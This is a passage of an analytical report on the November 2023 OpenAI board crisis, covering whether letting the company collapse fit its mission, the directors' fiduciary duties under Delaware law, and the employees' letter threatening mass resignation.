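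Toner could reply that this objection applies to letting OpenAI collapse that week, not to her general point. She could also say that employees can always threaten to leave for a less careful firm. If the directors must give in whenever that threat is credible, the staff can overrule them on anything they care about strongly enough, such as a delayed launch or a cancelled product. The nonprofit's control would then last only until its first serious disagreement with the employees. On this view, it was useful for the directors to make known that they would not always put the company's survival first, because otherwise anyone able to threaten to destroy the company would have known in advance that they would win.

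This argument has some merit, but the approach worked badly in November. A threat to let something collapse puts pressure only on people who would suffer from the collapse. By Monday the employees could leave together and work under the leader they wanted, so they had less to fear from the end of OpenAI than the directors did. A reputation for firmness is also most useful to a board that expects to face more threats, which a board whose employees have left does not.

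### Whether OpenAI was a cautious developer

Losing OpenAI could also have meant losing a developer that took safety seriously. Newton recounts that its founders thought no single for-profit company should control superintelligence. If OpenAI disappeared, businesses without a charity's board overseeing them would do a larger share of the most advanced research. Newton feared that the damage would spread beyond OpenAI, and expected it to be a long time before anyone else in the industry tried "anything other than the path of least resistance".

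The directors had reasons to think OpenAI was less cautious than its structure suggested. Newton cited a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT more because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot than because it was certain of the benefits. The directors had also just concluded that they could not rely on Altman for the information they needed to oversee the company. And OpenAI was not the only developer with a claim to be careful, since Toner had recently praised Anthropic for its restraint.

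Later events give this reply some support, though the directors could not have known about them. Campbell testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. Piedmont Exedra reported that at the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which was preparing for AGI. OpenAI also disbanded another team that worked on keeping AI under human control. Campbell said the mission would be difficult to achieve without that sort of work.

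But the directors dismissed Altman so that they could supervise the company. If they succeeded, OpenAI under a new chief executive would be more useful to the mission than before, and its collapse would be a greater loss. So they can't easily argue both that the dismissal had repaired OpenAI and that OpenAI was not worth much.

Their best answer is that the staff had ruled out a repaired OpenAI. Once most employees refused to work for anyone but Altman, the directors could either let him return and leave the board themselves, or risk having no company at all. How bad a collapse looked compared with his return depended on whether another board could supervise him. Someone who thought no board could would see little caution left to lose, while someone who thought more experienced directors might manage it would see a great deal. The employees were asking for new directors, not for Altman to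 run OpenAI without a board.

### What the directors owed employees and customers

A collapse would have hurt employees and customers, whatever it did for the long-term future. The employees wrote that millions of people used their products, and some of those people had presumably built businesses around them. The employees' own jobs were at stake, and many held shares they were about to have a chance to sell. The directors had not consulted any of the people who would be harmed. Toner acknowledged in testimony that the board had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer before the dismissal, according to Field and Lopatto.

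A duty to humanity includes employees and customers, but it gives their claims very little weight, since a few hundred employees would count for almost nothing against eight billion people. Most of us think that promises create obligations that do not shrink in this way. For example, a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance can't refuse to pay the builder who mended the roof on the grounds that the child needs the money more.

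A better reply is that investors and employees had signed OpenAI's warnings that the mission came first, so they had less reason to complain about losing a financial stake than shareholders in an ordinary firm would have. Employees could also find other work unusually easily. The directors owed customers, who had signed no such warning, at least enough notice to move to another supplier.

These obligations mostly concern how a company should end, and they don't imply that employees or customers had a right to keep OpenAI going forever. If the directors had decided to close OpenAI, they could have kept the service running for some months and paid what the company owed. In an uncontrolled collapse, nobody would have been left to do this, which is another reason such a collapse would have been bad.

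The case for accepting the company's collapse also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive and be dangerous. Lopatto, in Field and Lopatto, thought safe, beneficial AGI was a silly aim if superintelligence was impossible. On that assumption, there would be no vast benefit or danger to weigh against the harm to employees and customers, and the case would fail.

### A board that humanity did not choose

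The public had no say in choosing OpenAI's directors. According to Open Casebook's teaching text *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a fiduciary remains accountable to the beneficiary for any failure. OpenAI's directors were not accountable to the public in that way.

The lack of an appointment is the weaker part of this objection. A baby does not choose the trustee of its inheritance, but the trustee still has duties to the baby. If the objection disqualified the board, it would also disqualify everyone else who wanted to decide OpenAI's future that week. Humanity had not appointed Altman, the employees or Microsoft either, and none of them had promised in writing to put humanity first, as the directors had.

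The lack of correction is more serious. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did step in later, reaching an agreement with OpenAI before it restructured in 2025. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in 2026, says the agreement required the nonprofit to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board, but argues that it has failed to put the mission ahead of profit. Even a stricter agreement would have taken months to negotiate, and OpenAI's staff could have left in days.

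Directors whom nobody can correct in time should therefore be especially reluctant to take irreversible actions. Altman's dismissal was reversed within five days, but the company's collapse could not have been, because no attorney general could have ordered several hundred researchers to return to work.

The principle of choosing whichever option leaves more room to fix mistakes can also count against keeping a company going. If OpenAI were about to release something catastrophic, the release would be the act nobody could undo, and ending the company would be the more cautious choice. In November 2023 the directors were not claiming that any particular model was about to cause a disaster, so they had time to look for another solution. They would have had no similar room to fix a mistake if the staff had left.

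### Whether a duty to everyone excludes anything

Eight billion people want different things, and a director can describe almost any decision as good for them, so a duty to humanity may not restrain anyone. In the dispute over the dismissal, both sides appealed to the same purpose, and Sutskever did so on each side within about two days. The day after the dismissal, he suggested to employees that it had been necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", according to Platformer. By Monday he had signed a letter in which the employees accused the board of undermining the mission and said that the directors' resignation would best serve the mission, the company and the public.

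The mission concerns the effects of AGI, not everything that might be good for people. Under it, the directors could not keep a project going just because it was profitable, or favour a supplier in which they held shares. Schizer testified that charity directors must serve with care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, and that they may discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing it. Courts and regulators can enforce much of this without deciding what is best for humanity.

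A board that puts humanity first should also be able to say what it expects to happen to people if the company survives and if it doesn't. A director who has never compared the two is not following her duty to humanity, whatever she decides.

Toner's wording was weakest here. "Consistent with the mission" is a very low standard, because nearly everything is consistent with a goal that somebody else might achieve. OpenAI's survival and Altman's return were also consistent with it. The directors had to choose the outcome that was likely to be better, and the word "consistent" does not help with that choice.

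### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with numbers makes it easier to see what the directors would have had to believe. All of the figures here are invented. Suppose that the only thing that matters is the chance of a global disaster caused by AI, and that this chance is:

- 5 percent if OpenAI continues;
- 3 percent if it collapses and the staff scatter among many employers, because a team like that takes years to assemble again;
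- 6 percent if it collapses and the staff regroup at Microsoft, because they carry on at a similar speed with less oversight.

Let *p* be the chance that the staff regroup at Microsoft after a collapse. The risk after a collapse, in percent, is then 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p*, which is lower than 5 only if *p* is less than two thirds. A collapse would lower the risk from 5 percent to 4.5 percent if the directors thought the chance of regrouping was 50 percent, but raise it to 5.7 percent if they thought the chance was 90 percent.

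By that Monday, the chance of regrouping was probably well above two thirds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal. The company estimated that hiring Altman's team and many of the other employees on matching terms would cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. These preparations suggest that Microsoft expected them to come. Campbell's testimony shows that some who signed the letter did not want to go, and they might have looked for work elsewhere instead.

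On the Friday evening, the directors would have had more reason to expect the staff to scatter. If Toner spoke then, as the Times reports, she could have had some reason to believe that a collapse would slow things down. But according to the Journal's sources, the directors had not expected so many employees to be willing to leave, so they probably hadn't thought much about where those employees would go.

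Small changes in the guesses also change the answer a lot. The table assumes a 5 percent risk if OpenAI continues and varies the other two figures.

| Risk if staff scatter | Risk if staff regroup | A collapse lowers the risk if the chance of regrouping is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 67% |
| 3% | 8% | 40% |
| 4% | 6% | 50% |
| 3% | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, Microsoft is exactly as safe as OpenAI, so a collapse is an improvement if there is any chance that the staff will scatter. A director who thought Altman had already escaped the board's control might have believed something close to this, since Altman would lead the same people at either company. Nobody in 2023 could have known whether the right figure was 5 or 8 percent, and the difference could change the decision.

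The example counts only disasters, but the mission is for AGI to benefit people, so a collapse that delayed useful medicines or cheaper education would also be a loss. The example also omits the claims of employees and customers, and the possibility that a rival would speed up or slow down once OpenAI was gone. It assumes that the staff could regroup only at Microsoft, but Nadella testified that Altman and his colleagues were also talking about starting a new company, which might have been less careful than either OpenAI or Microsoft.

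It also treats "OpenAI continues" as a single outcome, when the directors were negotiating over several versions of it. Suppose Altman's return under a stronger board would have carried a 4 percent risk, which is also an invented figure. A collapse would then be worth accepting only if it brought the risk below 4 percent. With the original figures for scattering and regrouping, that would require the chance of regrouping to be less than one third.

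## Whether letting the company collapse would have broken the directors' legal duties

Toner's remark was a reply to a legal threat. She told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's lawyer had claimed on a call both that a collapse of the company would put the directors in breach of their fiduciary duties and that it would therefore be "illegal for us not to resign immediately". The people who described the call to The New York Times remembered a vaguer warning, so the lawyer may have put the point more carefully.

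### Whom the directors served

OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that the state's general corporation law applies to nonprofits largely as it does to businesses. Directors of a business owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, but a charity has no stockholders.

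The main authority on what this changes is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family foundation. Fred Kirby, who ran it, secretly gave his wife and four children the power to elect its directors. Two years later they and Fred voted his brother and two sisters off the board. The siblings sued, Delaware's attorney general joined them on behalf of the public, and they lost. The court held that Fred owed fiduciary duties "only to the Foundation", not to his fellow directors, and that he had to manage it for its charitable beneficiaries.

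By the same reasoning, OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to Altman or Brockman as colleagues. Fortune (2025) noted that they had none to the company's investors either, which is why they could dismiss Altman without warning Microsoft. However, the nonprofit also managed the company, and the manager of a partnership normally owes duties to the partners. Delaware lets partners change this by contract, and OpenAI's agreements put the mission first. The lawyer therefore needed to show that a collapse would wrong the charity, not just harm investors or employees.

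### Care, loyalty and obedience

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding, but it does not require them to be right. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware's judges defer to directors who acted loyally and carefully. The Delaware Supreme Court gave charities the same protection, writing that a court "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries". So the lawyer was wrong to make the breach depend on whether the company survived rather than on how the directors made their decision.

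A court would have looked at how the directors reached their decision to dismiss Sam Altman, and they were vulnerable on that point because they had apparently given very little thought to how staff, Microsoft or customers would react. Their duty of care also continued after the dismissal. Once hundreds of employees had threatened to leave, refusing to settle was a new decision, and the directors had to weigh the threat properly before making it.

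The directors' loyalty was easier to defend, because the independent directors had no equity to protect and Sutskever, who had equity, would have lost money in a collapse. A lawyer could still have argued that Toner was protecting her seat from a chief executive who had tried to take it. The Kirby case makes that claim hard to win, because the court assumed that Fred had "entrenched" his family's control but saw no ground to remove him without proof that the foundation had suffered financially or that he had gained.

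The duty of obedience applies only to nonprofits, and it binds directors to the organisation's stated purpose. A shoe manufacturer can switch to software if that pays better, but a charity for the blind can't become an opera company. The Delaware court described much the same duty as "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) says directors must be disciplined in serving the mission even when it is as vague as benefiting humankind.

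The nonprofit's legal purpose is the one stated in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation, so the wording matters. Aprill and colleagues quote OpenAI's certificate as saying that the nonprofit exists "to provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and that this technology will benefit the public. Not for Private Gain (2025), the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and says that "building AGI is not its mission".

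If the certificate quoted by Aprill and colleagues applied in November 2023, doing the research was part of the purpose. A board that let its research business collapse would have had to explain how it was still carrying out that purpose. If the wording in the open letter applied, the research was only a means to the purpose, and Toner's reply to the lawyer, which assumed that reading, is much easier to defend.

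### The hospital that wanted to sell its buildings

In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, examined what happens when a charity gives up its main activity. The hospital, which dated from 1869, was one of the country's leading specialty and teaching hospitals, but it was short of money. In January 1999 a cancer centre offered to buy its site. About five weeks later the board voted unanimously to sell to the cancer centre or another nonprofit health provider for about $45 million. It planned to close the hospital and run outpatient clinics in poorer parts of the city.

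New York law requires court approval when a charity of this kind sells nearly everything it owns. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed the sale. He accused the directors of breaching their fiduciary duty and of "waste of charitable assets", according to Healio's *N.Y. AG halts MEETH sale* (1999).

Judge Bernard Fried refused to approve the sale because the directors had not properly established that the hospital could not survive. They had decided to sell and then adopted a new mission that fitted the sale, on the advice of a firm that would earn 1 percent of the price if a deal closed. They had also valued the buildings but assigned no value to the working hospital, although two other hospital groups were offering to keep it open and cover losses or invest in it. Fried wrote that abandoning a charity's central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

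The hospital case is the most useful precedent for OpenAI's lawyer. OpenAI's directors had made no study showing that humanity would be better off without the company. If they had let it collapse and then said this was consistent with the mission, they would have been justifying the decision after the fact, as the hospital's board did. They would also have lost the same kind of value, since much of what investors were paying for was a working team.

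The precedent has limits. Fried applied a New York statute that required the hospital to persuade him to approve its sale, whereas anyone challenging OpenAI's directors in Delaware would have had to overcome the court's deference to them. He blocked the sale but did not order any director to pay damages. The hospital's certificate stated that its purpose was to run a hospital, so closing it came closer to abandoning that purpose than closing OpenAI might have.

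### How a charity can give up a business

Neither case requires a charity to keep a business forever. Aprill and colleagues explain that OpenAI's nonprofit could dissolve or change its purposes if it followed its bylaws and state law, which typically means notifying regulators. Delaware law might also let it sell its assets at fair market value and give the proceeds to another charity. Whatever it chose, its existing assets would still have to serve charitable purposes.

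Giving assets away can also be lawful. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, members of a foundation went to the Delaware Court of Chancery to challenge its grant of 55 percent of its net assets to another charity. On appeal, Delaware's highest court said the foundation's only duty was not to divert its property from the charitable purposes for which it was organised.

A charity's stake in a business is charitable property, like a building or a bank balance. The Kirby foundation owned 15 percent of the company Alleghany, and those shares made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. When the foundation exchanged them for American Express shares, all four of its directors had a personal interest in Alleghany, so the Delaware Supreme Court examined both the negotiations and the price before concluding that the exchange was fair.

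Suppose the stake held by OpenAI's nonprofit was worth $20 billion, an invented figure. The directors could have sold it and spent the proceeds on AI safety research, or given them to a charity with similar aims. Either way, $20 billion would still have been used for the public's benefit. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the stake might have become nearly worthless, and the nonprofit would have received nothing in exchange. Whatever Microsoft spent on hiring the team would have gone to the employees.

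A collapse is about the worst way for a charity to part with a business, since the charity is paid nothing for it. But it is not clearly "waste" in the legal sense, because the employees did not belong to the nonprofit and were free to leave. A court could hold the directors responsible only for their own decisions, such as dismissing Altman without a plan or turning down a settlement that would have kept the staff.

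### A better argument for the lawyer, and Toner's answer

The lawyer could have made a stronger argument than the one Toner describes. By that Monday, the directors knew that the nonprofit's main asset could be almost worthless within days. They had not concluded that the company was too dangerous to exist, and they could probably save it by agreeing on new directors and leaving. The Delaware Supreme Court had written that a charity would exceed its legal powers by taking any action that "jeopardizes its assets". On this view, directors who held out without weighing the loss would have been careless with property they held for the public.

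Taken literally, the sentence about assets would forbid almost everything a charity does, since running a clinic or buying shares puts assets at risk. The same court accepted that Fred had reasonably relied on a portfolio dominated by one company's stock. It did not need to decide what directors should do when protecting the assets would damage the purpose, because a foundation that invests money and gives away the income rarely faces that problem. If the two conflict, directors should put the purpose first, because the assets exist to serve it.

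But Toner could rely on the mission's priority only if keeping the company would have damaged the mission, and the directors did not claim that it would. By holding out, they therefore risked an asset they wanted to keep, hoping to end up with a company they could supervise.

A court would probably have tolerated the directors risking the company's collapse for several days. They had no financial reason to take that risk, they were negotiating, and supervising the company was their job. Aprill and colleagues thought the directors were "acting responsibly" in assessing whether Altman was serving the charity's purposes, if press accounts of the conflict were right. But that argument defends the dismissal, and it would have justified less of what the directors did afterwards as the danger to the company became clearer. Their defence would have been much weaker if they had let nearly everyone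 leave without comparing that outcome with the settlement on offer.

### Whether they had to resign at once

The lawyer's other claim, that the directors had to resign immediately, is weaker. A breach of duty allows a court to order a remedy, but it does not oblige a director to resign the same day. In the Kirby case, the court found that Fred had violated the foundation's certificate for eleven years by failing to appoint members. He had since appointed them, and the court left him in office.

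Resigning immediately could even have harmed the charity. Only OpenAI's directors could elect new ones, as Lincoln Daily News' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* explains. If all four had resigned that evening without choosing successors, nobody would have had the power under the bylaws to replace them.

Choosing successors was also the directors' responsibility. A US Justice Department opinion about the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty cites 1982 advice on Delaware law that directors of a nonprofit may not delegate the core duties of managing it to outsiders. OpenAI's directors could listen to the employees and investors, but appointing whomever those groups named, without judging whether those people would protect the mission, would have come close to such delegation.

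The hospital case gives the lawyer some support. One of the groups that offered to rescue the hospital wanted its directors to resign, and the board dismissed such offers as "giving the keys away". Fried answered that the board had "no independent vitality" and seemed to have confused preserving the hospital with preserving itself. OpenAI's directors could not treat their own seats as necessary to the charity. If they could have found successors equally committed to the mission and able to keep the staff, they would have had little excuse for staying.

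### Who could have sued

The attorney general of Delaware had the clearest right to sue. In the Kirby case he complained that the public should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official", and the court replied that Delaware law gave him the job. He had asked the court to add enough independent directors to end the family's control, rather than to remove the existing ones. A similar request would have been a plausible response to a crisis at OpenAI.

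California's attorney general might have acted to protect charitable assets in that state, but Aprill and colleagues say only Delaware can decide questions about the board's composition. They also call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits.

Directors can sue one another. After Sutskever said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal, Lincoln Daily News reported that he might be the only person outside government who could challenge it. Altman and Brockman may also have been able to, since the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that ousted directors may ask a court to review what happened. Charity directors do bring such cases. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), a bishop sued the board of the Sudanese relief fund he had chaired after it voted him off.

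Altman would still have faced two obstacles in suing the directors. Aprill and colleagues note that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf, and that members and directors are often the same people, so he might have lost his membership along with his board seat. A court would also have asked whether the dismissal harmed the charity or enriched the directors, not whether they had treated him fairly.

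Some investors considered suing but had few legal grounds. They could have argued that the nonprofit broke a specific term of their agreements, or that someone had defrauded them. Delaware law also adds to every such agreement a promise to deal in good faith, which the parties cannot waive. But it would have been difficult to show that the board broke that promise by putting the mission first, because the agreements stated that it would.

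Besides being sued for neglecting the company, directors could be sued for serving it too well. Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI and its directors in 2024. Brakman Reiser (2024) summarised his claim as being that they had let the charity's assets serve private profit.

### A lawful decision and a right one

The legal standard for directors in a case like this is relatively lenient, with good reason, since judges would otherwise end up running charities. In the Kirby case, the trial judge referred to Fred's "deceits" and thought he had shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but Fred still won. If OpenAI had collapsed, its directors might likewise have escaped liability because a court deferred to them or because no attorney general chose to sue, but neither outcome would have shown that humanity was better off.

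The directors could also have breached their duties by letting the company collapse, even if the collapse had made people safer. If they had acted on a hunch that the staff would scatter and the most dangerous research would slow down, and the hunch had proved correct, a court could still have found them careless with the charity's property because they had not tried to find out where the staff would go.

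## The employees' threat to resign

By the early hours of Monday 20 November, hundreds of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter to the board threatening to join Altman and Brockman at a new Microsoft subsidiary unless all the directors resigned. By the end of the day nearly everyone at the company had signed, including two people who had helped bring about Altman's dismissal.

### What the employees wrote

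The employees' main charge was about how the directors had acted. They wrote that the process by which the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from his seat had "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. The letter, which WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* printed in full, also contained more specific complaints:

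- The directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests.
- They had negotiated in bad faith with executives who were trying to stabilise the company.
- They had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days, against the company's interests.
- They had told executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

The employees threatened to resign unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and stepped down. Taylor was a technology executive who, according to WIRED, had close ties to Altman, the chief executive he would have to supervise. Hurd was a politician who had once sat on OpenAI's board. The employees wanted new directors but did not ask for an end to the nonprofit's control.

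The employees worded their threat loosely. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they would "take this step imminently". A signer could have thought she was promising to leave or only reserving the right to.

The employees also claimed to speak for the mission. They wrote that the directors' resignation would best serve "our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public", but they did not explain why or mention the Charter or humanity. Their reasoning seems to be in the letter's opening lines, where they called OpenAI the world's leading AI company and said its safety work "shapes global norms". If OpenAI does good by being in the lead, wrecking it harms the mission. That argument is reasonable and has some support in the Charter, but it leaves unclear how moving everyone to Microsoft would help.

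The employees did not write in their letter that Altman had been honest with the board, so someone who believed the accusations against him could sign it without contradicting herself.

### How the letter came about

Much of the planning happened by text message. Musk's lawsuit made the messages public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces them, with times that appear to be Pacific. On the Sunday evening Murati, still interim chief executive, texted Altman about her meeting with the directors while it was under way. She told him that they were "convinced about their decision". He asked whether the team should send its letter to the board now. "It won't matter," she replied. "They don't care if everyone quits."

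This was Murati's summary, not a quotation from the directors. According to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Doubting the threat could look much like not caring about it, particularly after one director had said that the end of the company would be consistent with the mission.

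Shortly before midnight Murati told Altman that she had thought about his proposal and was "on board". Neither described the proposal, but it was probably the Microsoft plan, since Altman added that if it failed to win the company back, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip". He then suggested "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". His message breaks off after "they don't even do", and he may have meant that nobody would actually have to quit.

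The staff had evidently thought of writing to the board before Altman suggested a petition. By midnight they also had somewhere else to work, possibly through Altman. That made their threat to quit much more frightening, because they could carry on working together the next day.

At 1:16 a.m. Murati asked Nadella to confirm a line for the petition saying that Microsoft had jobs for everyone "with the same compensation". She told him they were taking this out of the public document and would pass it on privately. The published letter mentions the jobs but not the pay. Murati gave no reason for the change. A promise about salaries would have fitted badly in a letter about the mission. It might also have annoyed Microsoft's own staff, who had been through layoffs and salary freezes, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting.

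Field reported from the trial that Murati was the first to sign. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft the petition, though she named neither the firm nor her source. The revolt was therefore less spontaneous than it looked that morning. Most petitions have organisers, and their signatories can still be sincere. But employees and reporters would have read this one differently if they had known that Altman had proposed a petition demanding, in effect, his own return.

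### The number who signed

The executives first used the signatures in private. In an exchange that began at 4:07 a.m., Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they had nearly 500 and would release the letter soon if the board did not resign immediately. The journalist Kara Swisher published the letter within hours, and the count rose all day. VentureBeat reported an early count of 505. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated the number through the day, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave a count for that Tuesday.

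| Time | Signatures | Total staff, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November, early morning | 505 | 700 | VentureBeat |
| 20 November, 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | Not given | McKay |
| 20 November, 5:10 p.m. Eastern | 738 | About 770 | WIRED |
| 20 November, end of day | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |
| 21 November | At least 725 | About 770 | Good Morning America |

The figure on the Tuesday was probably lower because reporters had different copies of the letter, not because people withdrew. The early reports also used a smaller staff total. The 505 signatures are 72 percent of 700 employees but 66 percent of 770. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees. Even if a few dozen did not, a large majority of employees had signed.

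### Why Murati and Sutskever signed

Murati has given a consistent reason for changing sides. At a conference in June 2026, she said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the decision might break the company apart, and that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't (凤凰网, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story). Her messages from the time support this. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella to make a public statement backing the team because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had started his own AI company.

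It also fits her history with Altman. Field reported that in September 2022 she wrote down her complaints about him and apparently shared them with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than to others. People who write such a memo to their boss usually want the boss to change, and she seems never to have asked the directors to dismiss him.

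Murati's signature is still awkward, because the employees complained that the board had given no written evidence, yet much of the written evidence the board held had come from her. She had also told Altman on the Sunday that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". The complaint may have been literally true, because the directors do not seem to have given the executives anything on paper. But hundreds of people signed below her without knowing that she had supplied much of the evidence they wanted to see.

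Sutskever's position was harder to explain because he had voted for the dismissal. On the Monday he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had "never intended to harm OpenAI". In his deposition he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so their reaction must have shocked him. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. At the trial he said he signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him telling the court, "I felt like I put my life into it."

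He did not take back the accusations. He had come to think that removing Altman would do too much harm, not that Altman was trustworthy. In 2026 he still defended dismissing Altman, saying that an organisation whose executives lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". He also criticised his fellow directors for accepting legal advice that "wasn't very good".

By signing, Sutskever called for every director, including himself, to resign, though he did not announce that he was leaving the board. He could not outvote the other three if they were determined to hold out, and his public signature probably had more influence than his vote.

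### What moved the others

Many employees clearly feared that years of work would disappear. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Loyalty to Altman mattered too, but the slogan that dozens of staff posted on the Sunday night, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was as much about the staff as about him.

The board's silence made things worse. WIRED reported that many staff were frustrated at how little they had been told, and that some stayed up all night debating what to do. Some might have sided with the board, since employees had been arguing before the dismissal about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, according to The Information. But at the company-wide meeting afterwards, at least two people asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The board had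 given no examples of Altman's conduct, so even employees who worried about safety had little reason to support it.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that people were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, Gizmodo reported. She also said that employees heard the choice described as either Altman's return or OpenAI's destruction. Toner had a strong reason to prefer an explanation in which the staff did not really reject her, but Business Insider also reported that some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. By Monday evening, only a few dozen employees had not signed, and Altman looked increasingly likely to be their boss again.

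OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They owned a share of the company that they could not sell on a stock market, but a tender offer was under way in which the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others would buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and Thrive had not yet sent the money. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

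Base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, and equity packages came to about $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI. One employee admitted to Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that a great deal of money and equity was at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. OpenAI later went ahead with the tender offer at the same valuation and invited former employees to join it, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

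Sutskever denied that money influenced him. He said in his deposition that, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth then, but by the trial it was worth about $7 billion. His denial is believable because he had voted for a decision that put that equity at risk. It is not evidence of the other signatories' motives, since most of them had not taken a similar risk.

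Fear for the work, loyalty, anger, pressure and money all gave employees reasons to sign. For most of them, it is impossible to tell how much each motive mattered, and many probably could not have said themselves.

### What a signature can and cannot prove

Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 747 signed the letter, or 97 percent. A count that high may be less informative about what the staff thought of the board than a lower one, because refusing to sign stood out once nearly everyone else had signed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of employees sincerely wanted Altman back and all of them signed, while the other 40 percent had doubts but nine in ten of them signed anyway because of pressure or money. The total would be 96 percent, almost the same as the actual figure. The first 500 signatures are probably better evidence of conviction than the last 200, though they came in the middle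 of the night with senior executives' names at the top.

Signing the letter did not commit anyone to leave. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and Wccftech, summarizing the reporting, wrote that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft. The sources were anonymous and spoke after the employees had won, when it was easy to claim they had never been serious. But their accounts fit with Murati's worry about losing researchers to other companies. An investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match researchers' salaries.

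If so, the employees could have been serious about leaving but bluffing about joining Microsoft. This complicates the case against letting the company collapse, which depended heavily on the staff regrouping under Altman. The letter and Microsoft's preparations suggested that they would, but later accounts suggest that more people might have scattered. The directors could not have known this on the Monday, and they had no safe way to find out, because testing the threat would have risked losing the whole team.

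### Whether the employees had a claim against the board

OpenAI said in 2019 that its employees, like its investors, signed agreements that put the Charter first. An employee who objected only that the board had endangered her shares would have been complaining about a risk she had agreed to take.

The employees as a group made a different complaint, that the directors were damaging the mission itself. People can agree that a purpose comes first and still think the directors have misjudged what it requires. A nurse at a charity hospital may accept that patients matter more than her pay. If the trustees dismiss the chief surgeon without explanation and operations stop, she can still object on the patients' behalf, and reminding her what she agreed about her pay would not answer her objection.

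The opposing view is that people with so much money at stake should not judge what the mission requires. OpenAI's own rules support this view, because they kept directors with a financial stake out of votes of this kind. By threatening to leave together, several hundred employees with shares gained more power over the outcome than any single director had. If owning shares was a good reason to keep a director out of a vote, it is hard to see why employees who owned shares should have been entitled to settle the question. However, the directors do not seem to have applied the rule to Altman's dismissal, since Sutskever held equity and took part.

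Someone with a conflict of interest should not make the decision, but what she says can still be useful. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, but she can be a witness in it, and the court can allow for the shares when it weighs her evidence. The employees' forecast that many of them would leave deserved a great deal of weight, because they were the ones who would do it. Their opinion that OpenAI's survival was good for humanity deserved less, because they would lose money if the board concluded otherwise. The directors should have paid most attention to employees whose decision about signing went against their sympathies. Campbell shared some of the board's worries about safety but signed because she thought Microsoft would be worse. She may have owned shares too, but the strength of her reason did not depend on them.

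Nobody disputes that the employees could quit. They had no duty to work for directors they did not trust, and they were entitled to warn the board before leaving. They also had a strong claim to an explanation. The board was asking them to keep building a technology it considered dangerous, under a leader they had not expected, and it had given no examples to support the accusation that led to the change.

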